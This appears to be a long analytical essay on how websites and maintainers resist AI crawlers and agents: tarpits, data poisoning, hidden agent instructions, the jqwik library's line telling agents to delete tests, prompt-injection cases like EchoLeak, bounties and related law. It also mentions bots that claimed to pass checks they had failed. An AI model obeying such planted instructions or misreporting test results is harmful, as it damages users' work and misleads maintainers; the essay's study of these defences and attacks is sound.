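A site can block a crawler instead of asking it to stay away. It can reject requests from internet addresses the crawler is known to use, but operators can easily change addresses. It can show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs, but these annoy visitors, and AI systems can now solve many of them. Some sites make the visitor's browser do a small calculation before each page loads. One reader hardly notices this, but the computing becomes expensive for an operator crawling millions of pages.

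Blocking crawlers can also make a site harder to find. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's view that small sites have to either accept this or allow AI training.

A site can avoid that choice by charging for access, if AI companies are willing to pay. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds a line to robots.txt that links to a file of machine-readable licence terms. RSL Collective (2025) announced version 1.0 as a standard developed with publishers and platforms including Yahoo and Ziff Davis. The RSL Collective says that all crawlers "must" follow the licence line before they use a site's content, but the line, like the rest of robots.txt, can't force them to.

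Few publishers have adopted the RSL License line in robots.txt. *RSL — License*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, lists only two publishers out of 502 whose files had the line, *Bild* and *The Guardian*.

RSL got its first paying customer in November 2026. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo will pay a blanket fee to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout. Each publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its work. Neither side has published the price. Yahoo helped to develop RSL, so the deal doesn't show that companies with no stake in the system will pay. The collective is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective.

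### Mazes for crawlers

A *tarpit* wastes a crawler's time by giving it an endless supply of generated pages. The best-known example is Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025. Each page it generates links only to more such pages, so a crawler that follows every link never finishes. Nepenthes sends the pages slowly, which keeps the crawler waiting without using much of the site's processing power. The site's owner can also fill the pages with babble, made by stringing words together according to how often they follow one another in a sample text.

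The tarpit Nepenthes doesn't distinguish AI crawlers from search engine crawlers, and its developer warned that a site using it might disappear from search results. A crawler can escape a tarpit by limiting how many pages it takes from any one site. Site owners can make a tarpit fairer by listing it in robots.txt as off limits, so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter it.

Cloudflare launched a more selective version, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. Customers have to turn it on, and it is available even on the free plan. When Cloudflare detects unwanted crawling, it adds hidden links to the site's pages that lead to decoy pages of text a language model wrote in advance. The company says it shows these links only to suspected scrapers and marks the decoy pages so that search engines won't list them. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because blocking alerts the crawler's operator, who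 then tries something else. The maze also helps identify crawlers, since a person is very unlikely to follow four such links in a row.

Cloudflare says it bases the decoy pages on real scientific facts unrelated to the site because it doesn't want to spread misinformation. That is a good reason, since a developer might train on the pages. But the pages were written by a language model, which can make mistakes. In its announcement, Cloudflare describes cleaning the pages to remove a security risk but doesn't mention checking the facts. It also calls the maze "AI-generated nonsense", which doesn't fit well with the claim of accuracy. Schneier, in *AI Data Poisoning*, quotes a news report that also questions whether the approach prevents misinformation.

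Using facts may also help commercially, because the decoys appear on customers' websites and few businesses would want false statements there. Still, AI Labyrinth mainly burdens the crawler's operator. If the pages are accurate, a model trained on them learns some irrelevant science and does little harm to its users.

### Text meant to damage models

The organisers of Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, intend to do harm. Futurism describes the project's aim as tricking AI companies' crawlers into collecting training data that sabotages their models. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, and they ask website owners to link to a supply of corrupted material, much of it computer code with subtle errors. An anonymous source told The Register that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

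SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says the project was inspired by research showing that even a small amount of malicious data can affect a model. In the best-known result of this kind, 250 documents were enough, but the attack relied on a rare trigger phrase, so the result isn't very encouraging for Poison Fountain. Subtly wrong code has no such phrase and competes with all the correct code in the training data. Developers also filter what they collect, as TechRadar points out. The project might make filtering more work without affecting the models much.

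If Poison Fountain succeeds, the harm will spread well beyond AI companies. For example, a programmer could unknowingly copy an AI model's faulty suggestion into a hospital's software.

*Discourse Poison Fountain* is a plugin that adds Poison Fountain's material to Discourse, a popular forum software. By default, it lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file never collect them. This doesn't protect people who use models from developers whose crawlers ignore the file.

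Other campaigns don't defend a website. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. Coordinated false posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski mentions a milder example, an invented cat in a top hat that Google's AI Overviews described as speaking Cantonese. The cat is unlikely to hurt anyone, but people who search for news about a president want the truth, and the posts about Trump targeted an answer that anyone might read.

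### Who else gets caught

Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, argues that automated access to websites lets journalists investigate discrimination, researchers find security flaws, the Internet Archive preserve old pages and shoppers compare prices. She accepts that AI bots can overload a site, but objects to companies using technical standards to protect their business models.

Even a study of robots.txt may have run into such barriers. Mehri's team requested only the robots.txt file from each site, once, and identified their program honestly. Seven of the 600 sites in their original sample refused the request, possibly because a firewall had classed it as unwanted.

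Defenses against crawlers can also catch disabled people. A blind visitor may be unable to solve a visual CAPTCHA. A screen reader may read out a link hidden only from sight, leading the visitor into a maze. Cloudflare reduces this risk by showing its links only to suspected scrapers, but a site that runs its own tarpit may not take that precaution. Some disabled people use AI assistants to read pages for them, so a site that blocks every AI system shuts them out.

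These side effects are a good reason to target behaviour, such as ignoring robots.txt or making thousands of requests, rather than every automated visitor. They also make serving false text harder to justify than blocking, because a researcher whose program is blocked knows that something is missing, while one who collects false pages may publish the errors.

### What courts have held about ignoring robots.txt

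In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, among others, claimed that OpenAI broke this law by ignoring the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's sites. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. He compared a robots.txt file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI*, 2025).

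Ziff Davis tried to add an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt and then reprogrammed its crawler to bypass the file. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused because the claim that OpenAI had bypassed an access control would still have failed. The file has no effect unless the crawler's maker chooses to obey it, so it doesn't control access in the sense the law requires. But Stein didn't decide that OpenAI was free to copy the pages, and he let some of Ziff Davis's other copyright claims continue.

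Technical barriers have done better in court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a case about SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs out of its search results. Reddit accused SerpApi of selling a tool that gets around SearchGuard, and the AI search company Perplexity of using that tool to obtain Reddit posts. The defendants argued that SearchGuard wasn't an access control because any person could read the same results. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.

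That ruling lets most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead, but Reddit still has to prove them. A California court dismissed Google's own case against SerpApi because Google hadn't given enough detail about its licences. Still, the decisions suggest that an American site has a stronger DMCA claim if it puts up a barrier than if it relies on robots.txt.

The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has been less useful against crawlers. In 2022, at a preliminary stage of a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court held that collecting public pages probably wasn't access "without authorization".

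European law gives a website's stated preference more weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable. An opt-out can therefore make copying unlawful even if it doesn't block the crawler. The opt-out doesn't bind research organisations that mine works for scientific research, because the directive gives them a separate exception.

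An opt-out may not hold up in court if software can't interpret it. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who relied on an opt-out that a picture agency had written in ordinary prose. He hadn't shown that software could have interpreted it in 2021, when the copying took place. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models promise to respect machine-readable preferences, which reduces this uncertainty. Cooper says most of the largest American and European model developers have signed.

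### What lawyers and publishers expect from contracts

Some publishers hope that contract law will protect them where the DMCA didn't. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists breach of contract as one of the two main legal theories against crawlers that ignore robots.txt. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that publishers were adding terms to their websites that allow crawling only for search. They planned to invoice AI companies for any other crawling and sue those that didn't pay.

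A publisher would first have to convince a court that the crawler's operator had agreed to the terms, which is hard if nobody at the company ever opened the link to them. US copyright law may also override state-law claims that are really about copying. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim of unjust enrichment for that reason, and the judge in Reddit's case did the same. A contract claim isn't identical, but the publishers' plan could face a similar objection.

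### Is it legal to poison training data?

No court seems to have decided whether a website owner or an artist is liable for poisoning a model. Legal commentary has mostly been sympathetic to artists. Yacura's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* treats Glaze as purely defensive and Nightshade as more aggressive, but presents both as ways for artists to protect themselves when lawsuits are slow and expensive.

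Computer misuse laws are the most obvious legal threat to a website that feeds crawlers poisoned data. The US statute makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to make a program work less well or data less reliable. A prosecutor could argue that either law applies to poisoning.

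The owner's defence would be that they never entered anyone's computer. They published pages on their own site, the developer's crawler copied them, and the developer chose to train on them. This argument seems strong for an artist who uses Glaze to stop imitators. It is weaker for Poison Fountain, whose organisers have said publicly that they want to damage AI systems and have built a supply of bad data to do so. Listing the poisoned pages in robots.txt should help an owner, because it gives the crawler's operator a clear chance to avoid them.

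Property damage laws fit less well, because a poisoned model may give bad answers while the computers that run it work normally. In England, criminal damage covers only physical property, and changing a computer's contents doesn't count unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. American courts have allowed some claims for interference with computers, but California's highest court requires harm to the system itself or to its owner's use of it.

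A false story about a real person may be defamatory whether people read it on the original page or in an AI summary. Intending to fool only machines is unlikely to be much of a defence for the person who posted it.

A developer that sued over poisoning would also have to show which of the billions of pages in its training data had damaged the model. That could mean revealing what it had collected, including pages whose owners had asked it not to crawl them.

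## What do security researchers and software maintainers allow?

Security researchers worried about computer misuse laws long before anyone poisoned training data. Someone who breaks into a product to show that it's unsafe does much of what a criminal does, so researchers developed customs that set them apart. They test only systems they own or have permission to test, try not to harm anyone, and report weaknesses privately to the maker. They publish once the maker has had time to fix the problem, often 90 days.

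Many companies give written permission for security testing, and some pay for useful reports through a *bug bounty*. HackerOne, which runs these programmes for other companies, treats research as good faith if its only purpose is to test, investigate or correct a flaw, it is designed to avoid harm, and the results are used mainly to make systems and their users safer, which rules out extortion. Researchers who are unsure whether a test is acceptable should try to find out before running it.

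These customs can work for prompt injection. In 2025 Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. It told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers, and the flaw became public in June. Bush and Gray describe this case, known as EchoLeak, as an incident in which a malicious email reportedly caused a leak, but Microsoft said no customers were affected.

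### A flaw without a complete repair

Microsoft closed one route into one product, an assistant that still reads emails from strangers. Bush and Gray advise companies to assume that some prompt injections will succeed, because no technique inside the model reliably stops them all. An agent is most dangerous when it can read sensitive data, receive text from outsiders and send data out, a combination security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". A vendor can remove one of these abilities even if the model remains just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

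This makes it hard to decide when to publish. A researcher who finds wording that works on many models has no single maker to tell, and there is no date after which the wording is harmless. Waiting for a complete repair could mean never publishing, and users would then not know to limit what their agents can reach. The custom works better when the researcher reports a specific way to cause a specific harm, as Aim Security did, because the maker can then block it.

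Permission is also harder to get for tests of indirect injection. Most older tests involved a researcher and the owner of one system. An indirect injection can involve the developer of the model, the company that built an assistant around it, the owner of the website that carries the text, and the person whose assistant reads it. The developer may welcome the test but can't agree to it on behalf of the others.

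### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not meet the usual definition of a security flaw. The programme covers cases where an attacker's text takes over someone else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, must also comply with the terms of any third parties.

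OpenAI's bounty programme excludes *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to break its own content rules, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on specific dangers such as biological risks. Google launched a separate bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, with a similar exclusion. It offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for the most serious attacks, such as text that makes an assistant take actions its user didn't want, but excluded cases in which a model only writes something it shouldn't.

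Conferences and courts have punished hidden instructions that no model followed. A bounty programme needs proof of an effect, since an instruction that fails gives the company little to repair. But OpenAI's threshold is high. An injected email that succeeds only 20% of the time wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who sent ten of them, each with an independent chance, would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The threshold presumably spares OpenAI's staff from reports they can't reproduce, but it doesn't separate dangerous attacks from harmless ones.

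### Promises not to sue

A *safe harbour* is a promise that researchers who meet certain conditions won't face legal action. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

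Losing an account matters more in AI research than in most older security work, because researchers without access can't test a model that runs only on its developer's servers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Later that year the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' platforms and terms rather than from the ban. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the existing exemptions as "limited allowances".

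In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. According to HackerOne's guidance, the company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw the protection afterwards.

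New HackerOne programmes include its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne named Anthropic and other large customers when it announced the AI version, but didn't say which, if any, had adopted it. Adopting it doesn't expand what a company's bounty programme covers, so a company can promise not to sue over jailbreak research and still refuse to pay for it.

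*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, calls for safe harbours that would protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Researchers would have to show, afterwards if necessary, that they had met the safe harbour's conditions. The proposal notes that developers could promise most of this by contract without waiting for legislation.

HackerOne's promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a researcher tests a chatbot by posting a hidden instruction in an online shop's reviews, the chatbot's maker can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind the shop or its customers.

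### The Linux kernel experiment

A dispute in 2021 concerned researchers who had tested people without their agreement. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few small changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each change appeared to fix a minor bug but would have helped to create a security flaw, and the researchers wanted to see whether reviewers would notice. According to their paper, they revealed the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a change, and none of the flawed code entered the kernel. The university's ethics board had decided that this wasn't research on human subjects.

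In April 2021 another member of the group sent more faulty changes. The group said a new bug-finding tool had produced them, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another experiment. He wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on", banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. Kernel developers then had to recheck 435 of the university's contributions. Most were correct, but 39 needed fixing.

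The experiment showed that reviewers can miss a deliberate flaw, which is a real weakness. But it took up the time of maintainers, some of them volunteers, who had no chance to refuse. Companies also send their own staff fake phishing emails without warning, but the company has at least approved the test. The kernel's guidelines for researchers now set a stricter standard. Anyone may study the public record, but active research on developers' behaviour needs the explicit agreement of the individual developers involved.

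The kernel maintainers' complaint also applies to tests that deceive other people's AI agents. Although an agent can't object, its operators can, because they have to repair whatever it does.

### Tests on live agents

Some of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found hidden on GitHub may have been unannounced tests of this kind. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects with public bug bounties. The accounts that posted the attacks were mostly well established. Their median age at posting was 2.8 years for the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed.

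Nakibly and Babo nevertheless counted all six as attacks, because the services could receive real passwords and a project's maintainers can't tell a successful test from a theft. They excluded 11 other items that couldn't do harm and were recognizable as tests, for example because they sent data to an address that can't receive any. Claiming to be a test wasn't enough if the text also asked an agent to run commands. They write that an unverifiable claim of this kind "costs an attacker nothing". Elliott's claim to have been auditing a court had the same weakness.

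A responsible tester should also clean up. The Minnesota researchers told maintainers about the flaws before anyone could merge them. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 hidden attacks on GitHub were still online and unedited, so another agent could read them.

Researchers can often learn what they need without involving strangers' agents. Nakibly and Babo copied the 43 attacks and ran them offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Kong's group published pages about invented brands on the live web, but the researchers themselves asked commercial AI tools about those pages. Other people could in principle have come across the pages, but a false product description is much less dangerous than an order to leak a password.

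### Asking agents to identify themselves

Software maintainers also write instructions for other people's agents, usually because they receive more contributions than they can check. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty, and how GitHub began letting maintainers limit pull requests to approved collaborators.

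Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes how the maintainer of a popular list of tools for AI systems set a trap for bots after pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. In March 2026 the maintainer added a note to the contribution guide promising faster approval to automated agents that put a particular mark in their pull request titles. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the mark. The maintainer guessed that another eight also came from bots, which would bring the bots' share to about 70%.

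The promise was false, since the maintainer used the mark to give priority to contributions from people. That is a mild deception, and some of the bots had claimed to pass checks that they had failed. The maintainer then wondered whether the identified bots could be made to do extra work. This is more questionable, because an agent's computing costs money and whoever pays for it hasn't offered it to the project. Nakibly and Babo count it as an attack when an account requires visiting agents to promote its projects before fixing a bug.

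The trap prompted a debate at Godot, a free program for making video games. The project forbids contributions written entirely by AI. In April, StarryWorm (2026) proposed a similar note in *Add self-disclosure for AI bots*. By then, the original trap had caught more than 400 pull requests. Another maintainer asked whether any evidence showed that a false promise worked better than a plain request, and nobody knew of a comparison. One contributor worried that newcomers would read the note and conclude that the project lied to them.

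Godot's maintainers settled on an honest request for agents to disclose themselves, placed in a comment that ordinary readers don't see. They agreed to consider a trap later if this failed, but one maintainer firmly rejected a suggestion to put bait in every code file. Hiding the request is hard to object to here, since the project would be willing to make it openly. StarryWorm expected the note to miss some bots but never to cause a person to be mistaken for one. That seems roughly right for bots working alone, though the disclosure can't show whether an agent wrote all of the code or only the description.

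Godot (2026) later announced a policy that requires people with three or fewer accepted contributions to get permission before they propose new features or major rewrites. The policy doesn't depend on detecting AI. It is harder on honest newcomers than a hidden note is, but a bot can't avoid it by ignoring an instruction.

Some contributors use AI and don't want to say so. When Bitcoin Core's developers discussed instructions for agents in *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), someone raised the risk that an agent would accidentally reveal that a contributor had used it. Another developer replied that people who don't read their own submissions have only themselves to blame, because the project already requires them to understand what they submit.

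*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) reports that two Linux projects turned that idea into a test in 2026. NetworkManager, which handles network connections, tells agents to use an obscure word for a book thief in anything they write to the project, and its automated checks search for the word. systemd, which starts and manages other programs, tells agents to add a line to a prominent file whenever they change the code. The line contains a request for a person to remove it to confirm that they have reviewed the work.

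systemd's version has an advantage over most traps because it tests what the project cares about. The project allows AI-written code, and its *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, openly requires contributors to disclose the tools they used. Someone who reads the agent's work will find the extra line and delete it, which is exactly what systemd wants. NetworkManager's word catches only people who don't notice it or don't wonder why it's there.

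### A library that told agents to delete code

On 25 May 2026 the German developer Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs. In this version, each test run printed an instruction telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The library then erased the line from the screen, so a person watching would miss it, but an agent reading the saved output would still see it. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out that the maintainer had added the line on purpose and nobody had broken into anything.

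*Protestware* is software that its maintainer alters in protest. The term became common in 2022. That January, the maintainer of colors and faker, two widely used JavaScript packages, replaced their code with endless loops. In March, node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Other packages only displayed messages against the war in Ukraine. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, argued that sabotage did more harm than good and suggested that developers protest in ways that don't damage anyone's system.

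*protestware for coding agents* (2026) places jqwik closest to the packages that displayed messages, because the library itself deletes nothing. That describes the code accurately but is too generous about the intent. A maintainer who displays a banner wants readers to consider an opinion. Link's instruction could do harm only if a program obeyed it, and the person who lost their tests might never have seen it.

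Link believes that generative AI is unethical and that a project is entitled to oppose it. He called the line "openly communicated resistance". That description was partly justified, because anyone could find the line in the source code and the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. But many projects install updates to their testing tools with little review, and the user who complained found the line in an update that an automated tool had proposed. Advising people not to use agents also doesn't warn them that the software includes a line meant to get their work deleted.

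Security scanners were unlikely to detect the line, since they look for suspicious behaviour such as unexpected network connections, and jqwik only printed some text. The release also came from the rightful maintainer through the normal process. Chiang similarly argues that limits on outside contributors don't help with other attacks, in which malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted.

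Users reacted mainly by moving away from jqwik. The person who reported the line removed the library from their project, and a maintainer of a well-known database driver said he would look for another testing library. The danger may have been small, at least with newer tools. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code flagged the instruction for one developer and didn't follow it.

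Link at first left the line in, but within days the project was telling people not to use version 1.10.0. Its replacement, 1.10.1, has a message saying that AI agents must not use the library and should ignore its test results. Users can turn the message off. The new message is much easier to defend because it destroys nothing and states the maintainer's terms. It is still meant to override what the user asked the agent to do, and an agent that ignored failed tests could leave a bug in someone's program.

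### Is it theft to extract a product's instructions?

Some people use prompt injection to learn how a product works. Companies that build on a language model usually give it hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, and users can sometimes get the model to reveal them. This is direct injection, because the user types the request into the product.

On 20 June 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued the medical networking company Doximity in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Doximity had used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor may not obtain a secret by "improper means", but may work it out by *reverse engineering*, which means studying a lawfully obtained product.

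Bush and Gray think prompt injection would probably count as improper, because it uses deception to make a system disclose what it was designed to withhold. They cite a 1970 case, *duPont v. Christopher*, in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to learn about a secret process. The flight was legal, but the appeals court still found the method improper. In a 2020 case, *Compulife v. Newman*, the court similarly recognised that someone can misuse an interface that is open to the public. As of September 2026, no court had definitively decided whether prompt injection is reverse engineering.

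The strength of the argument depends on what the user typed. Pretending to be the product's developer deceives the system in a fairly ordinary sense, but simply asking for the instructions doesn't deceive anyone.

A defendant could also argue that the owner hadn't protected the secret. The court in *duPont* didn't expect the company to put a roof over an unfinished plant to stop an unforeseeable kind of spying. But prompt injection is foreseeable, and Bush and Gray themselves tell companies to assume that some attempts will succeed. A company that relies only on the model to refuse may struggle to show that this was a reasonable precaution.

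The OpenEvidence case may not settle the question, because the company also accuses Doximity employees of posing as doctors to get access. If OpenEvidence proves that, a court could find the means improper without deciding whether the prompts alone were improper.

Extraction is sometimes welcome. OpenAI's bounty programme accepts reports of model outputs that reveal the company's proprietary information about reasoning, and may pay researchers who report them privately.

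## Which arguments separate defence from manipulation?

The argument that no person was lied to can't separate defence from manipulation, because almost anyone who misleads an AI system can make it. It would excuse the litigant who hides an instruction in a motion as well as the artist who alters a picture.

### Does deceiving a machine wrong anyone?

An English judge ruled in 2007 that lying to a computer can be fraud. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes how Renault offered cheaper cars to members of an airline pilots' association and their families. Over ten months, a company called Fleetpro placed 217 orders through the scheme, but only three came from people who qualified. A Renault assistant typed the orders into a computer, which recorded them as discounted sales. The judge, Richard Seymour, held that a person can make a fraudulent statement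 to a machine that acts for someone else, if the machine would have handled the truth differently. Renault still lost, because it had made a profit on every car and couldn't prove that the lie had cost it anything.

On this reasoning, the victim is whoever the machine acts for. Someone could wrong a language model itself only if it had interests, and the conferences and courts that punish hidden prompts haven't relied on the idea that it does.

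English criminal law is stricter than the civil rule under which Renault lost. A false statement submitted to a device can be fraud even if nobody loses anything, provided the person acted dishonestly and meant to gain by it or to expose someone else to a loss. ICML's organisers and Judge Spader in Connecticut similarly treated the attempt as the offence. Victims have to prove a loss to get compensation, but a conference or court can act to protect its own process without one.

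Many hidden prompts contain no false statement. "Give a positive review" is an order, which can't be true or false. The deception comes later, when an editor takes the resulting review for a judgement of the paper, although the paper's author dictated it. Similarly, a judge may take a slanted summary for a neutral one, and a shopper may take a company's boast for an AI tool's own finding.

Tricking a machine wrongs hardly anyone when nobody who is owed honesty relies on the result. When Glaze makes a model misread an artist's style, the person who gets a poor picture is usually trying to copy the artist. When a crawler gets caught in a tarpit of nonsense pages, its operator loses some computing time, but nobody believes the nonsense unless a model later trains on it.

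### Concealment and good intentions

Hiding text does not by itself make a practice wrong. The hidden text in Elliott's case deserved suspicion, but ICML also hid its detection prompts, and software projects on GitHub hide notes to their own agents merely to keep them out of people's way. A practice can also be wrong without concealment, since Germain published his invented hot-dog contest in plain view and AI tools still repeated it as fact.

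A better test is whether the practice could be announced without defeating its purpose. A conference could announce that it hides instructions in papers to detect AI-written reviews, as long as it kept the marker phrases secret. Some reviewers would then take more care, which is what the organisers want. An author can't announce that a paper contains a hidden request for praise, because the organisers would reject the paper.

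Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015), in *Obfuscation*, noticed a similar difference among ways of resisting surveillance. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. The book predates current chatbots, but its arguments apply well to data poisoning. One of their examples, the browser extension AdNauseam, clicks on every advertisement. The clicks spoil the advertising company's profile of the user whether or not the company knows about them, but they work as a protest only if it does.

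Good intentions are no more reliable a test than openness, because people whom organisers and courts caught claimed to have them. The Waseda professor said the aim was to counter lazy reviewers, Elliott said it was to audit a court, and a Brazilian lawyer said he wanted someone to address his argument. Some of this may be true. Brunton and Nissenbaum require defensible means as well as a legitimate aim. Lin's test for traps avoids the problem of motive because it depends on the instruction in the text, whatever the author says afterwards.

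### Who gains, and who pays?

Personal gain is a poor general test for separating defence from manipulation. It does mark an important difference between a hidden request for praise, which helps the person who wrote it, and ICML's marker phrases, which helped no author. But an artist who uses Glaze hopes to keep customers, which seems acceptable, while the organisers of Poison Fountain apparently gain nothing by supplying websites with corrupted code and may do much more damage.

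Brunton and Nissenbaum see nothing wrong with accepting a service but refusing to supply honest data in return, provided the method is freely available to others and leaves people who don't use it no worse off. If either condition fails, the user needs a stronger justification. A secret method that puts everyone else at a disadvantage is the hardest to defend.

Hidden praise is that hardest case. Authors who use it keep it secret, and honest authors may lose places at the conference because of it. It would also be useless if everyone did it, since the organisers could no longer learn anything from the reviews. Glaze, by contrast, is free, and if every artist used it, copiers would have less to work with. In the meantime, a copier may pick an artist who doesn't use it. Brunton and Nissenbaum compare this to a predator that catches the slower prey, and would put most of the blame on the predator.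 I think that's right for Glaze, whose users do nothing to send the copier to anyone else.

Their theory seems at first to excuse job applicants who hide instructions in résumés. It favours people who have less power or knowledge than the institutions that collect their data, and an applicant who faces unexplained screening software has a good claim to be the weaker party in both respects. The argument draws partly on the philosophers John Rawls and Philip Pettit. Rawls held that a just society should choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Pettit held that people are unfree when someone else *can* interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does.

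An applicant who tricks an employer's screening harms honest applicants, who are just as weak. Rawls's principle should protect them too. It supports demanding that employers explain their screening or let people appeal, but it doesn't support secretly getting ahead of other applicants.

### Authority and consent

Authority over the process distinguishes ICML's organisers from an author who hides a prompt, just as it distinguishes a judge from a litigant. It is less clear who has authority when two people each control part of the process, as when an artist controls a picture and a developer controls the model trained on it. The developer might say that the training data is its property and that artists have no right to spoil it. Brunton and Nissenbaum reject this kind of argument from data collectors, because property rights don't settle who is entitled to the value of other people's data.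 Even people who have authority have it only within limits. Johannes Link controlled the jqwik library, but he wrote a line telling other people's agents to delete tests that he didn't control.

Consent can settle some of these cases if the right people give it. ICML's reviewers had mostly accepted the ban, whereas the Linux maintainers had not agreed to anything. This difference fits how most people reacted to the two cases.

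A warning is weaker than consent, and it may not reach everyone affected. Listing poisoned pages in robots.txt warns the crawler's operator, but not the people who later use a model trained on those pages.

### What may an owner do to an uninvited reader?

A website owner might reply that the crawler was not allowed on the site. This is a good defence of a tarpit that only disobedient crawlers enter. It also distinguishes the tarpit from résumés and court filings, which people submit to be read. How much the owner may do to an uninvited reader is a question for the law of *self-help*, which covers what people may do to protect their own rights without going to court.

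For about ten years, people kept breaking into an empty farmhouse in Iowa that belonged to Bertha Briney. She and her husband Edward boarded up the windows and posted signs against trespassing. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door so that it would fire when the door was opened. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot permanently injured his leg.

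Katko pleaded guilty to larceny, but he also sued, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) upheld the award, holding that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The majority reasoned that owners can't use a device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person, even if they post a warning. One judge dissented, arguing that the jury hadn't properly decided whether the Brineys meant to injure anyone or only to frighten them. Iowa has since made it a crime to set a trap that can seriously injure a person, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017).

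The decision rests on the value of human life and safety, so it doesn't forbid wasting a crawler's time. An intruder's wrongdoing permits some responses but not others, though, and the decision's reasoning offers a practical way to tell which: ask whether the defender could do the same thing in person. A site owner could refuse to hand over a page, or give an unwelcome visitor dull and irrelevant facts. Link couldn't have gone into a user's computer and deleted the tests himself, so it's hard to see why he should be free to have the user's agent do it.

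A trap also goes off no matter who triggers it. The Iowa court cited a case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and another in which one killed a boy at a chili stand. Online, a trap might catch a blind person using a screen reader, or a researcher. The harm is unlikely to be fatal, but the owner has the same duty to consider who else might come in.

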